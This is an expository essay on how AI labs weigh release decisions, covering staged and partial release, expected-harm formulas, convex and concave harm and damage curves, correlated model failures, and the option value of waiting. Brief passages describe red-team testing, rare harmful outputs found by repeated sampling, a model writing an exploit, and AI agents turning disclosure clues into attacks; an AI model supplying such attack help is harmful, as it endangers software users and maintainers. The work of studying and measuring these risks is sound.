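# How the shape of harm functions should govern AI deployment decisions

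## What a lab weighs when it decides whether to release a model

An AI lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that trains large AI models. Once a lab has trained a model, it has to make a deployment decision, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as settling whether, how and under what conditions people get access to a system. The lab can release the model fully, release it in part, or hold it back. A release brings benefits to users and income to the lab, but also some chance of harm, which for the most capable models could include large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Economists and engineers have long studied how to weigh the chance of a bad outcome against its size, and much of the vocabulary for discussing deployment decisions comes from their fields.

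### The options

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on over 100 experts, arranges release options by how much access outsiders get. At one end, nobody outside the lab can use the model. With hosted access, people use it through an app, and with API access, their own programs send it requests. In both cases the weights stay on machines the lab controls. Further along, the lab publishes the weights for anyone to download. At the far end, it also publishes the training data and code and places no restrictions on use.

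Full release means that anyone may use the model, hosted or downloaded. Partial release limits who may use it or what they may do with it. Anthropic did both at once in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available by application to organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber-capable models, with unrestricted access only for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners. Labs restrict access partly because defenders and criminals can use the same abilities. In testing, for example, Mythos took 31 minutes to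 write an exploit, a program that attacks a software flaw, for a known vulnerability in the core of Windows, according to the same article.

A lab can also release a model in stages, to a growing share of users, with a chance to stop at each step. In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, by model size instead, publishing four versions over nine months, smallest first. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the larger versions wrote more reliably and worried the lab more, and that what it learned from the smaller ones could guide how it handled the larger ones. For hosted models, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that starting with a small group of users limits the damage from any flaw, and that the provider can update or withdraw every running copy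 with little disruption. Stability AI also planned a staged release, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Holding a model back also has downsides, most obviously that people outside the lab lose whatever good it would have done them. Anthropic reports that before their release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped its engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Publishing a model's weights has benefits that a hosted service does not fully replace. Bengio and colleagues mention benefits to researchers with little money who can study and adapt the model, speakers of minority languages, and users who want to keep sensitive data on their own devices. Partial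 release also loses some of the benefit, because safeguards can block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was working to reduce these false positives.

Holding a model back doesn't reduce the harm to zero either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate inside both labs over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also traces some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An unreleased model's weights can also be stolen, which would give the thief the model without the lab's safeguards. A lab should therefore compare the expected harm and benefit of releasing a model with the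 nonzero harm and benefit it expects from holding the model back.

### Probability, severity and the harm function

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, set out the standard way to organise the harm side of this comparison. They reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence.

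The consequence needs splitting in two. Severity, x, is the physical or economic size of a bad outcome, such as the number of deaths or the dollars lost. The harm function, h(x), turns severity into loss of welfare, meaning how much worse off people are. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and severity xᵢ, then:

Expected harm = p₁h(x₁) + p₂h(x₂) + … + pₙh(xₙ)

Engineers often skip the second step and multiply probability by damage directly, which amounts to choosing h(x) = x. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* calculates the expected loss from a single event this way, in euros per year.

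A serious failure is an outcome that does harm above a stated level, and p, without a subscript, is its probability. A lab could take this level from two American laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), these laws define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A lab that adopts this level calculates p by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes above it.

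Suppose a lab foresees three possible results from the first year of a release: a 98.9% chance of no damage, a 1% chance of $100 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of $10 billion. With the line at $1 billion, p is 0.1%. With h(x) = x, expected harm is $11 million, of which $1 million comes from the $100 million outcome and $10 million from the worst one. If the worst outcome were $100 billion in damage instead, expected harm would rise to $101 million, but p would still be 0.1%.

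### Three meanings of "the shape of harm"

"The shape of harm" can refer to any of three curves, and people arguing about AI releases often switch between them.

One thing a lab weighs is the harm function, which describes how welfare loss grows with severity. Harm is convex if each further unit of severity does more harm than the one before. A household that loses a hundred dollars goes without a meal out, but if the losses continue until its savings are gone, the next hundred comes out of the rent. Harm is concave if each further unit does less harm than the one before. The first coffee stain on a white shirt ruins it for a job interview, and the fifth hardly matters. For example, h(x) = x² is convex, and the first three units of severity add 1, 3 and 5 to the harm. The square root of x is concave, and the same three units add 1, then about 0.41, then about 0.32. Harm is linear if every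 unit adds the same amount, so that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one. A lab that treats harm as convex gives the worst outcomes more weight than in proportion to their severity, which can change its decision about whether to release a model.

The scale-damage curve, D(s), gives physical or economic damage as a function of how widely the lab releases the model, s. How that damage affects welfare is a separate question. The curve might be convex. If one hospital's AI system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but if every hospital runs the same model and it fails everywhere, there is nowhere to send them. The curve might also be concave. If the few people able to do great damage with a model are among its first users, releasing it to a million more people adds little damage.

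Anterola and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that harm rises in proportion to exposure. They estimate how much harm AI would add to cybercrime if anyone could use a model through a public API, then multiply by an exposure factor for each way of releasing it. The factor is 1 for public API access and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for published weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. With their central figures, a lab would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep expected yearly harm under $1 billion, and to about 0.74% to keep it under $500 million. They offer these figures as illustrations. They also assume that twice as many users would do twice as much damage. The proportionality in their model isn't evidence for this, because it follows from defining the exposure factor as harm relative to public access.

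The last curve is the distribution of severity, which gives the probability of each size of outcome. Kaplan and Garrick draw it as a "risk curve" showing, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much. The far end matters most here. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are rare but still common enough to affect the average. Wealth has a fat tail and height does not, because a single billionaire in a full theatre can hold nearly all the audience's wealth, while the tallest person alive would barely change its average height. If AI damage is distributed more like wealth than like height, a lab can learn little about its expected losses from its records of ordinary incidents.

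All three curves fit into one expression. If flaw i shows itself with probability pᵢ and does damage Dᵢ(s) when the lab releases the model at scale s, expected harm is the sum of pᵢh(Dᵢ(s)) over all the flaws. The curves are easy to mix up. If doubling the scale of a release quadruples the expected loss of welfare, damage may grow with the square of scale while each dollar of damage counts the same, or damage may only double while welfare loss grows with the square of damage. A lab could in principle use incident records to find out which is true, because they measure damage, but it could not use them to determine what h ought to be, which is partly a moral judgement about how much worse it is to lose a thousand lives than one. A fat tail can also make extreme outcomes dominate the sum even when h is linear, so somebody who worries most about catastrophe need not believe that harm is convex.

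### Irreversible releases and irreversible harms

Something is irreversible if it is impossible or very hard to undo. The word applies separately to a release and to the harm it causes.

Hosted releases are mostly reversible. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for every customer. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that customers began to regain access on 1 July.

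If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have had that effect. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down their copies of a published model, which deters casual misusers, but anyone determined can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of published models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and no one can recall the weights.

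A reversible release can still do irreversible harm. If somebody had used Fable 5 during its first three days to plan an attack that killed people, switching the model off would not have undone the deaths. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a model too weak to be dangerous does no harm, and Bengio and colleagues accept that for such models the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. A published model might also do damage that people can repair, such as producing spam until better filters catch it. The worst case is a published model that helps someone start an epidemic, because neither the release nor the deaths can be undone. A lab needs to know whether the release, the harm or both would be irreversible, because each affects the value of waiting differently.

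### Probability first or shape first

There are two broad views about what a lab should consider. The first, "probability first", is that the lab should look mainly at p, the probability of serious failure, and release the model once p is low enough. This matches one ordinary use of the word "risk". In the Hoover Institution's guide to quantitative risk analysis, risk can mean simply the probability that a system fails within a given time, or, in a fuller sense, the whole distribution of outcomes.

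The best short reason to consider probability first is that testing can change a lab's estimate of p, while the losses from failure and from delay stay roughly the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, proposes that a lab release a model if the probability that it is unsafe, times the loss from releasing an unsafe model, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the loss from a needless delay. If the loss from an unsafe release is a hundred times the loss from a delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no worse than 1 to 100. A lab that begins with even odds then needs at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm rate is one in a hundred, and at least 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand. The first number is feasible with present practice, but the second is not.

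So the rule is practical for common failures and much less so for rare ones. It also represents the harm from an unsafe release as a single number. Whoever sets that number must already have a view about how bad the worst outcomes are and how much they should count.

On the second view, shape first, the lab should begin with how harm grows as outcomes get worse. Kaplan and Garrick give the best short reason. They reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which they call "clearly not the same thing at all". They were not writing about AI, and they wanted decision-makers to see the whole risk curve instead of its average. They did not say that harm is convex, so anyone who wants a lab to give disasters extra weight has to argue for that separately.

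The two views can disagree about which of two models to release. Suppose one has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion in damage and the other has a 0.1% chance of causing $40 billion, so the expected damage is $40 million for each. A lab that puts probability first releases the second model because it is twenty times less likely to cause damage. A lab that starts from the shape of the harm function, and judges that harm grows with the square of damage, releases the first because the second has twenty times the expected harm.

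## When the curvature of harm changes the decision

Some release decisions don't depend on how harm grows with severity. If a model can fail in only one way and the lab knows how bad that failure would be, the lab can decide from the probability of failure alone. The harm function matters when failures vary in severity, and the scale-damage curve matters when the lab can choose how widely to release the model.

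### One failure of known size

Suppose that a model fails with probability p, causing a loss of welfare L, and that if it doesn't fail it brings a benefit B. If holding the model back is worth nothing, the lab should release it when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which is the same as:

p < B/(B + L)

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the lab should release the model when p is below 1%. The red-team rule in the previous section, which compares the loss from an unsafe release with the loss from a needless delay, has the same form.

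The harm function affects this decision only through L. The linear function h(x) = x, the convex function h(x) = x²/100 and the concave function h(x) = 10√x all give a harm of 100 when severity is 100, so three labs that used them would make the same decision about a model whose only failure has that severity. If the severity were 400, the harm would be 400, 1,600 or 200, and the labs would disagree. With a benefit of 4, their thresholds for p would be about 1%, 0.25% and 2%. Each lab would still have a single threshold and would need only p to apply it.

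In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) compares the expected harm from all outcomes above some level with a simpler product, the probability of passing that level times the harm at it. They are equal only if every outcome above the level does the same harm. A lab that uses the product counts every worse outcome as if it did only the harm at that level. In the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of $10 billion in damage, with the line for a serious failure at $1 billion, the product is $1 million, but the outcome adds $10 million to expected harm. As the level rises, the ratio of the expected harm above it to the product approaches one for a bell curve but stays above one for a fat-tailed distribution.

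### When severity varies

If severity varies, a lab can't calculate expected harm by putting the average severity into the harm function. Suppose that a failure has a severity of 0 or 200 with equal probability, so that the average is 100. With the convex function above, the harms are 0 and 400, which average 200, twice the harm at a severity of 100. With the concave function they are 0 and about 141, which average 71. The general rule is Jensen's inequality:

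E[h(X)] ≥ h(E[X]) if h is convex, and E[h(X)] ≤ h(E[X]) if h is concave

Here X is the uncertain severity and E means the average over its possible values. The inequality holds because a straight line between two points on a convex curve lies above the curve, and the average of two harms is a point on that line.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four definitions of what makes one uncertain quantity riskier than another with the same average: it equals the other quantity plus noise, everyone with a concave utility function likes it less, it has more probability in its tails, or it has a greater variance. They proved that the first three are equivalent to each other but not to the fourth. A mean-preserving spread adds probability to the tails by moving it from the middle of a distribution towards both ends, without changing the average. Rothschild and Stiglitz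 wrote about quantities that people want more of, but their result implies that, for losses, a mean-preserving spread never lowers expected harm if the harm function is convex and never raises it if the function is concave.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses the same idea to define what makes one risk to life more catastrophic than another. Its example is the US President and Vice President flying to the same ceremony, where each plane crashes independently with probability p. If they fly together, both die with probability p. If they fly separately, exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p), and both die with probability p². The expected number of deaths is 2p either way, but flying together spreads the outcomes further apart. Someone who wants them to fly separately for this reason is catastrophe averse, though it takes experiments to find out whether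 most people are.

A lab might face a similar choice between two models that each fail with probability 1%. When model A fails, the severity is always 100. When model B fails, it is 10 nine times in ten and 910 otherwise, which also averages 100. B's failures are therefore a mean-preserving spread of A's. If the lab releases any model whose expected benefit is greater than its expected harm, its decisions are:

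| Harm function | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B | Released if benefit is 0.8 | Released if benefit is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, h(x) = x | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither | Both |
| Convex, h(x) = x²/100 | 1.00 | 8.29 | Neither | A only |
| Concave, h(x) = 10√x | 1.00 | 0.59 | B only | Both |

The figure of 8.29 is 1% of (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8,281), so nearly all of it comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. The choice of function matters only for benefits between 0.58 and 8.29. Above that range, both models pass under all three functions, and below it, neither passes under any. The decision can change even if harm grows more slowly than the square of severity. If h is proportional to x raised to some power, and h(100) is still 100, then B fails at a benefit of 2 once the exponent is above about 1.35.

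The example also shows how curvature compares in importance with p. When harm grows with the square of severity, variation in severity multiplies expected harm by 1 + (standard deviation/mean)². For B this is 1 + 2.7², or 8.29. To release B at a benefit of 2, a lab with the convex function would have to cut the probability of failure from 1% to about 0.24%. If the lab could be wrong about p by a factor of a hundred, it should probably improve that estimate before worrying about curvature. If it knows p to within a factor of two, the shape of the harm function is the bigger uncertainty.

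A lab that looks only at p can also rank either A or B as safer, depending on the severity threshold it sets for a serious failure. With a threshold of 5, p is 1% for both. With a threshold of 50, p is 1% for A and 0.1% for B, so B looks ten times safer. With a threshold of 500, p is zero for A and still 0.1% for B, so A looks safer.

Knowing that harm is convex is enough to rank two models only if one model's losses are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. For example, model M's failures might have a severity of 0 or 200 with equal probability, while model N's have a severity of 90 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,090 in the other. Both average 100, and M has the slightly higher variance. If harm is h(x) = x²/100, the average harm of a failure is 200 for M and 199 for N. If it is h(x) = x³/10,000, which is also convex, the average is 400 for M and about 1,367 for N. A lab comparing these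 models therefore has to decide how convex harm is. Rothschild and Stiglitz prefer to define greater risk by mean-preserving spreads rather than by variance, which can rank risks that their definition leaves unranked.

Spread can also help when it affects benefits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same theorem to a firm that will invest in an AI system only if it turns out to be worth more than it costs. The firm's payoff can't fall below zero, which makes it convex, so a wider spread in what the system might be worth raises the average payoff. If the firm had to deploy the system regardless, only the system's average value would matter.

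### Choosing how widely to release

A lab that can release a model to only some people also has to choose the scale of the release, s, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Suppose the model fails with probability 1%, the benefit is 1.2s, and every unit of damage counts the same, so only the scale-damage curve D(s) is nonlinear.

If D(s) = 100s², expected damage is s² and the net benefit is 1.2s − s², which peaks at 0.36 when s = 0.6, compared with 0.2 for full release. Beyond 60% of full scale, each further user adds more expected damage than benefit. If D(s) = 100√s, the net benefit is 1.2s − √s. Full release is again worth 0.2, but any release below about 69% of full scale is worse than none. At 10%, for example, the benefit is 0.12 and the expected damage is 0.32. The best decision in this second case is therefore always either full release or no release, and with these numbers it is full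 release.

Partial release can be worthwhile even when full release would do net harm. If the benefit in the convex case were 0.9s instead of 1.2s, full release would produce a net loss of 0.1, but release at 45% of full scale would produce a net gain of about 0.2. A lab that considered only full release or none would withhold the model and miss that gain.

With the original benefit and convex damage, the best scale falls smoothly as the probability of failure, p, rises. Full release is best when p is 0.6%, 60% of full scale when p is 1%, and 30% when p is 2%. With concave damage, the lab should release fully if p is below 1.2% and not at all if it is above. Mistakes about p therefore lead to larger losses near that threshold. A lab that believes p is 1% when it is really 2% loses 0.18 compared with the best decision if damage is convex, and 0.8 if it is concave. Concave damage therefore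 gives a lab a stronger reason to estimate p accurately before releasing anything.

The curves also affect how much protection a staged release gives. If the lab stops when it has reached 10% of users, the damage from a failure is 1% of the full amount in the convex example and 32% in the concave one. The lab may still learn something from the stages in the concave case, but stopping early avoids less of the damage.

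### Harms that may be convex in scale

Damage might be convex if many copies of a model fail together, but only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of failures spread out over time. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. On average, one hospital's system fails per day, whether the hospitals use separate systems that fail independently or all share one. But with a shared system, all 100 fail together on one day in a hundred. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, expected damage is the same either way. If damage grows with the square of the number, because the hospitals can't take each other's patients, expected damage is 100 with a shared system and about 2 with separate ones.

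A flaw in shared software can affect many users at once. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites, released an emergency fix for two flaws that let attackers take full control of a server. Attackers were already using the flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*), and governments and companies worldwide took websites offline that day (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). PHP is not an AI model, although OpenAI took part in the research on the flaws. The episode is good evidence that failures can be correlated, but it doesn't show whether 70% of websites failing together is more than seven times as bad as 10% failing.

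AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, can have the same weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents running on one model can all fail on the same input. Having agents check each other then gives less protection than it seems to, because they may agree on a wrong answer.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly different models behave. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, and looked at the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value could not explain. These leftover parts were correlated, and more strongly so between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If N models have leftovers with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then, by the formula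 that Ross and colleagues use, the variance of their total is:

N(1 − ρ)σ² + N²ρσ²

The independent part of the variance grows in proportion to the number of models, while the shared part grows with the square of that number. If damage depends on this variance, the damage will be convex in the number of models.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders replaced a growing share of traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed true value more closely as their share rose. When the same models all read commentary falsely stating that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors rose steeply with the AI share, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was AI. That rise could still be linear, however, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

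Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about everyone using the same algorithm. In their main example, hiring, if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or each use their own. This argument doesn't apply to hospitals, where the number of people harmed isn't fixed in advance. But they also point out that separate algorithms are likely to make correlated errors, partly because developers train them on overlapping data. So a partial release may not prevent many correlated failures if the people the lab turns away use a similar model from another company.

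Damage might also be convex because the people who deal with it run out of capacity. The clearest figures come from hospitals. In *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, French, Hulse and colleagues (2021) estimated that if intensive care units across the US were 75% full, 12,000 excess deaths would follow two weeks later, and that above 100% there would be 80,000. Some of this curvature probably comes from their method, negative binomial regression, which normally fits an exponential curve. They also caution that full units are a sign of wider strain and not a direct cause of the deaths.

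Other hospital studies support this. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, which covers 8,516 COVID-19 patients in US veterans' hospitals, found that the risk of dying was nearly twice as high for patients in intensive care at times of peak demand as for those treated when demand was low. If twice as many patients each face twice the risk, four times as many die. *Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care* models English hospitals in the winter of 2020–21. It predicts no extra deaths from a lack of beds under optimistic assumptions about demand, and between 49,178 and 103,735 under pessimistic ones. In that model, a lack of beds causes harm only when demand exceeds capacity, so the harm curve is flat up to that point and steep after it.

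Maintainers of open-source software are among the people who may run out of capacity to deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) reports that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time. Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that people can easily generate reports of security flaws with AI, but that he and his colleagues need hours or days to assess each one. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. If a team can assess ten reports a week, it has no backlog when eight arrive each week, but when twelve arrive, about a hundred are unread after a year. These sources are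 evidence that maintainers are overloaded, but they don't show how much damage the overload does. Many of the reports are also useful, and Stenberg says their quality is now high.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gives a formula with this kind of curvature for a firm that deploys AI more widely within its own organisation. The expected loss from security breaches is:

λθα²/(α + d)

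In Choi's model, α is how widely the firm deploys the AI, d is its spending on defence, θ is the AI's capability, and λ sets how much damage a breach does. Wider deployment raises both the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), and the damage from one, λθα. Expected loss is the product of the two, so if d is 1, doubling α from 1 to 2 multiplies it by about 2.7. Expected loss becomes closer to linear in α as deployment outgrows defence, because a breach is then almost certain and only the damage can keep growing. Choi assumes this formula and doesn't estimate it from data, but it shows how expected loss can be convex without any correlated failures.

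### Harms that may be concave in scale

Damage is likely to be concave if most of it happens once a single wrong person learns something. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a software flaw into a working attack. If he is right, one disclosure may be enough for many attackers to exploit a flaw, and further disclosures of the same flaw add little damage.

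The probability of at least one leak has a concave curve too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the probability that at least one of n requests gets a dangerous answer. If request i gets one with probability qᵢ, this is:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

If every q is one in a million, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 10,000 requests, 63% for a million and almost 100% for ten million. A lab that cut use from ten million requests to one million would block 90% of the requests but remove only 37% of the risk. At low volumes, though, the risk is nearly proportional to use, and the curve bends noticeably only when the expected number of leaks gets close to one.

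Small tests can easily miss rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Whether the damage from such answers is concave in their number depends on what they contain. If the first one lets someone publish a method for making a weapon, the rest may add little damage. If each gives bad medical advice to a different person, expected damage rises in proportion to use.

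Published weights are an extreme case because one person with a copy can give it to everybody, so the lab no longer controls s. Stability AI lost control this way when the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked before their planned publication.

A lab that is worried about leaks should therefore care more about who its first users are than how many it has. This is why Anthropic's practice of giving Mythos only to organisations that apply for it makes sense. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a period that a lab commits to before general release, and finds that the best period is longer for a larger jump in capability and shorter when delay has greater downsides. In its expert-panel estimates for real models, the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview improved attacking skills more than defending ones.

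A single release can involve both kinds of curve. An attack method might need only one leak to spread, and the attacks that follow might overwhelm the people who fix software. The lab then has to estimate a separate curve for each harm, because a release small enough to limit the overload may still allow the leak.

### Counting the same harm twice

A convex harm function exaggerates large losses if severity is already measured in units of welfare, because that measure already includes everything that makes them bad. The purpose of h is to convert deaths or dollars into welfare. Suppose that a lab applies h(x) = x²/100 to the failures of model B, then mistakenly applies it again to the results, which are already in units of welfare. B's expected harm goes from 8.29 to about 686, while A's stays at 1.00.

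Rheinberger and Treich show that a lab that curves welfare itself may have to accept worse odds for everyone. Suppose two people's lives depend on a coin toss. In the first situation, both live if it lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In the second, heads saves one of them and tails saves the other. Adding up welfare makes the situations equally good, since on average one person lives in each. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life, also ranks them equally. A planner who prefers to be sure of saving one person needs a further curve over total welfare, which makes the planner risk-averse about welfare itself. But each person has an even chance of living in both situations, so the planner might choose the second even if the first gave both people slightly better odds. The planner's choice between policies could also depend on the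 welfare of people whom the policies don't affect. A lab therefore needs a separate argument for curving welfare itself.

The objection is much weaker if the measure of severity leaves out some of the harm. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a claim by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. One reason to agree is that the survivors would also lose most of their doctors, farmers and government. A lab that counts only the immediate deaths can use a convex harm function to account for these further losses. If it also counts the later deaths and lost income, severity is already larger, and the harm function should be closer to linear.

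The same applies to overloaded hospitals. French and colleagues estimate deaths, so their figures already include those caused by the strain on hospitals. A lab that measures severity by the number of patients needs a convex h to reflect that strain, but a lab that measures it by deaths does not. To avoid double counting, a lab can ask what the thousandth unit of severity does that the first doesn't. If it fills the last hospital bed, the lab should count the resulting deaths once, in D(s), x or h. If the lab's only answer is that a thousand deaths together are worse than a thousand apart, it is making a moral claim.

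## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

So far, we have assumed that the lab makes each deployment decision once and for all. But a lab can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. If it holds the model back this year, it can still release it next year, when it may know more about the model's dangers. Waiting can therefore be better than releasing now, even if releasing now is better than never releasing. Economists first worked out when this is true by thinking about forests and wild land.

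### The two-period model

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who must decide whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how valuable it will be. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice, whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral (care only about the average outcome).

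The model has two periods. In the first, the planner either preserves the land (d = 0) or develops it (d = 1). Development is permanent, so only a planner who preserves the land can choose again in the second period. First-period benefits, B₁(d), are known. Second-period benefits, B₂(d, θ), also depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a medicine.

If the planner will learn θ before the second period, preserving the land now is worth:

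B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the planner will learn nothing, the second-period choice has to rest on averages, and preserving is worth:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The difference between these is the quasi-option value, the value of what the planner will learn before the later decision, given that the planner doesn't take the irreversible step now. It is never negative, because choosing the better use of the land after seeing θ does at least as well on average as choosing beforehand. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove this in *Option Value* with Jensen's inequality, which the previous section applied to harm. Here the convex function is the maximum, so the convexity comes from the planner's freedom to choose, not from how bad the outcomes are.

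Their example, which is partly hypothetical, is a remote part of Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. Plant breeders might use the plant to make corn cheaper to produce, but Fisher and Hanemann assume only a 25% chance of any such benefit. The expected future benefit is $3.11 billion if the planner develops the land and $0.76 billion if the planner preserves it. Preserving the land still has a quasi-option value of $328 million, because development would destroy the plant before anyone knew its worth. The planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop whenever the immediate benefits of development were larger.

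Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns doesn't depend on whether the land is developed. This is reasonable for research on a wild plant, but less so for an AI model if some of its harms show only when people use it, because a lab that waits then learns less than one that deploys.

### Publishing a model now or later

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns the model into a rule for decisions. The net present value, NPV, is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. The simple option value, SOV, is what it is worth to be able to act in the second period, compared with never acting, if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. Writing QOV for the quasi-option value, the decision-maker should act now only if:

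NPV > QOV + SOV

The rule should include the simple option value because someone who waits loses only the difference between the value of acting now and the value of acting later, not the whole net present value.

Suppose a lab is considering publishing a model's weights. The model would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is an 8% probability that it would also do harm of 10 in each period. The lab weights both periods equally. If it publishes now, the expected net benefit is 1 − 0.08 × 10 = 0.20 per period, so the net present value is 0.40. Never publishing has a value of 0, so a lab that had to publish now or never would publish.

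If the lab waits and learns nothing, it can publish in the second period and expect 0.20, which is the simple option value. If it learns for free before the second period whether the model is harmful, it will publish only if the model is harmless. The probability that the model is harmless is 92%, and publishing it would then bring a benefit of 1, so waiting is worth 0.92. The quasi-option value is therefore 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72. Since 0.72 + 0.20 is greater than 0.40, the lab should wait.

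Comparing what the lab loses by waiting with what it gains leads to the same answer. The lab gives up the first period's expected net benefit of 0.20 and avoids an 8% chance of a net loss of 9 in the second period, which is an expected loss of 0.72. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states the rule for business investment: a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

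If the probability of harm is p, publishing now is worth 2(1 − 10p) and waiting is worth 1 − p. The lab should therefore publish now only if p is below 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. If it had to publish now or never, the threshold would be 10%. When p is between these two figures, a lab that ignores the option to wait would publish too early, even if it estimated p perfectly.

This result requires neither convex harm nor risk aversion, since the lab in the example counts every unit of harm equally and cares only about averages. Irreversibility and the prospect of learning still lower its threshold as much as raising harm from 10 to 19 per period would in a one-time decision. If harm were also convex in severity, the figure of 10 might be larger, which would lower both thresholds.

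The gap is wider for a release that lasts longer. If people would use the model for ten periods instead of two, and the lab still learned whether it was dangerous after the first, the threshold for publishing now would be 1 in 91, or about 1.1%, while the now-or-never threshold would still be 10%. By waiting one period, the lab would give up a tenth of the benefit of a harmless model and avoid all the harm of a dangerous one.

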